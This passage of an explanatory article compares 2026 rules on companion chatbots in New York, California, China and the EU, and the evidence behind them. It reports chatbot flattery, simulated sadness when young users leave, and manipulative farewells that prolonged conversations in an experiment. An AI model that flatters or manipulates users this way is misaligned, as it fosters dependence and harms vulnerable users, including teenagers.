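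"I care about you" would almost certainly break the New York rules, and "I think" might, depending on whether an opinion follows. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have barred both because it also prohibited "I", "my" and "me". Legislators removed that item, which is consistent with experiments that found little harm from "I" alone and less over-reliance when answers included "I'm not sure, but".

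The sponsor's New York State Senate announcement cites "the most current research on AI companions" and tragic outcomes. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that her memo also describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. The ban on flattery has the best experimental support, from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' work on approving replies, but their participants were adults. The strongest evidence on claims of emotion comes from the steering-vector trial, which also studied adults and varied several features at once.

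California regulates the design process for chatbots more than their wording. Most of Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, applies from July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators that admit children must assess the risk of specific harms, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a chatbot. They must also undergo independent audits and turn off lasting conversational memory by default. The law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to systems capable of meeting social needs even if nobody designed them for companionship.

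Supporters relied heavily on Raine's death. In a California State Senate press release, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan called it "not an edge case" but a warning. A single case like this can't show which expressions contributed. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), acknowledges that companion chatbots can support and comfort people as well as harm them. Mandatory risk assessments could eventually provide better evidence if companies have to test individual features and publish the results.

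China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, target emotional dependence in users of all ages. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes a ban on "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence or damage real relationships. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Services such as work assistants are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Another article of the rules requires providers to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them to prolong the conversation, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This restriction best matches the evidence from a randomized experiment, in which manipulative farewells kept people talking.

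Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) explains the Chinese rules in general terms, citing the rapid growth of these services and increasingly prominent risks, including emotional dependence. Providers must submit safety assessments, but Just Security points out that these don't score dependence as a separate category. They may therefore reveal little about which designs cause it.

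Developers have mostly applied restrictions by type of product or user. Just Security reports that the Chinese assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed user-built personas around the deadline but kept their general-purpose features. Some users had modelled personas on dead relatives. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed Doubao users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Tappin's question matters here because a user who moves from Doubao to Maoxiang may read more declarations of affection than before. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users it judges likely to be under 18 a version with safeguards, including some against romantic role-play.

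The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to a significantly harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but, as Tappin notes, it doesn't specify what to compare that decision with. A court that compares the chatbot with no chatbot could reach the opposite verdict from a court that compares it with the same chatbot using plainer words.

Researchers could compare American states that have companion chatbot laws with states that don't. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists 12 states with such laws, and neither New Jersey nor Pennsylvania is among them. Researchers could follow teenagers in those two states and in New York, starting before January 2027, and compare the changes in their sleep, friendships and chatbot use. This would measure the combined effect of New York's restrictions,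 but not the effect of each one.
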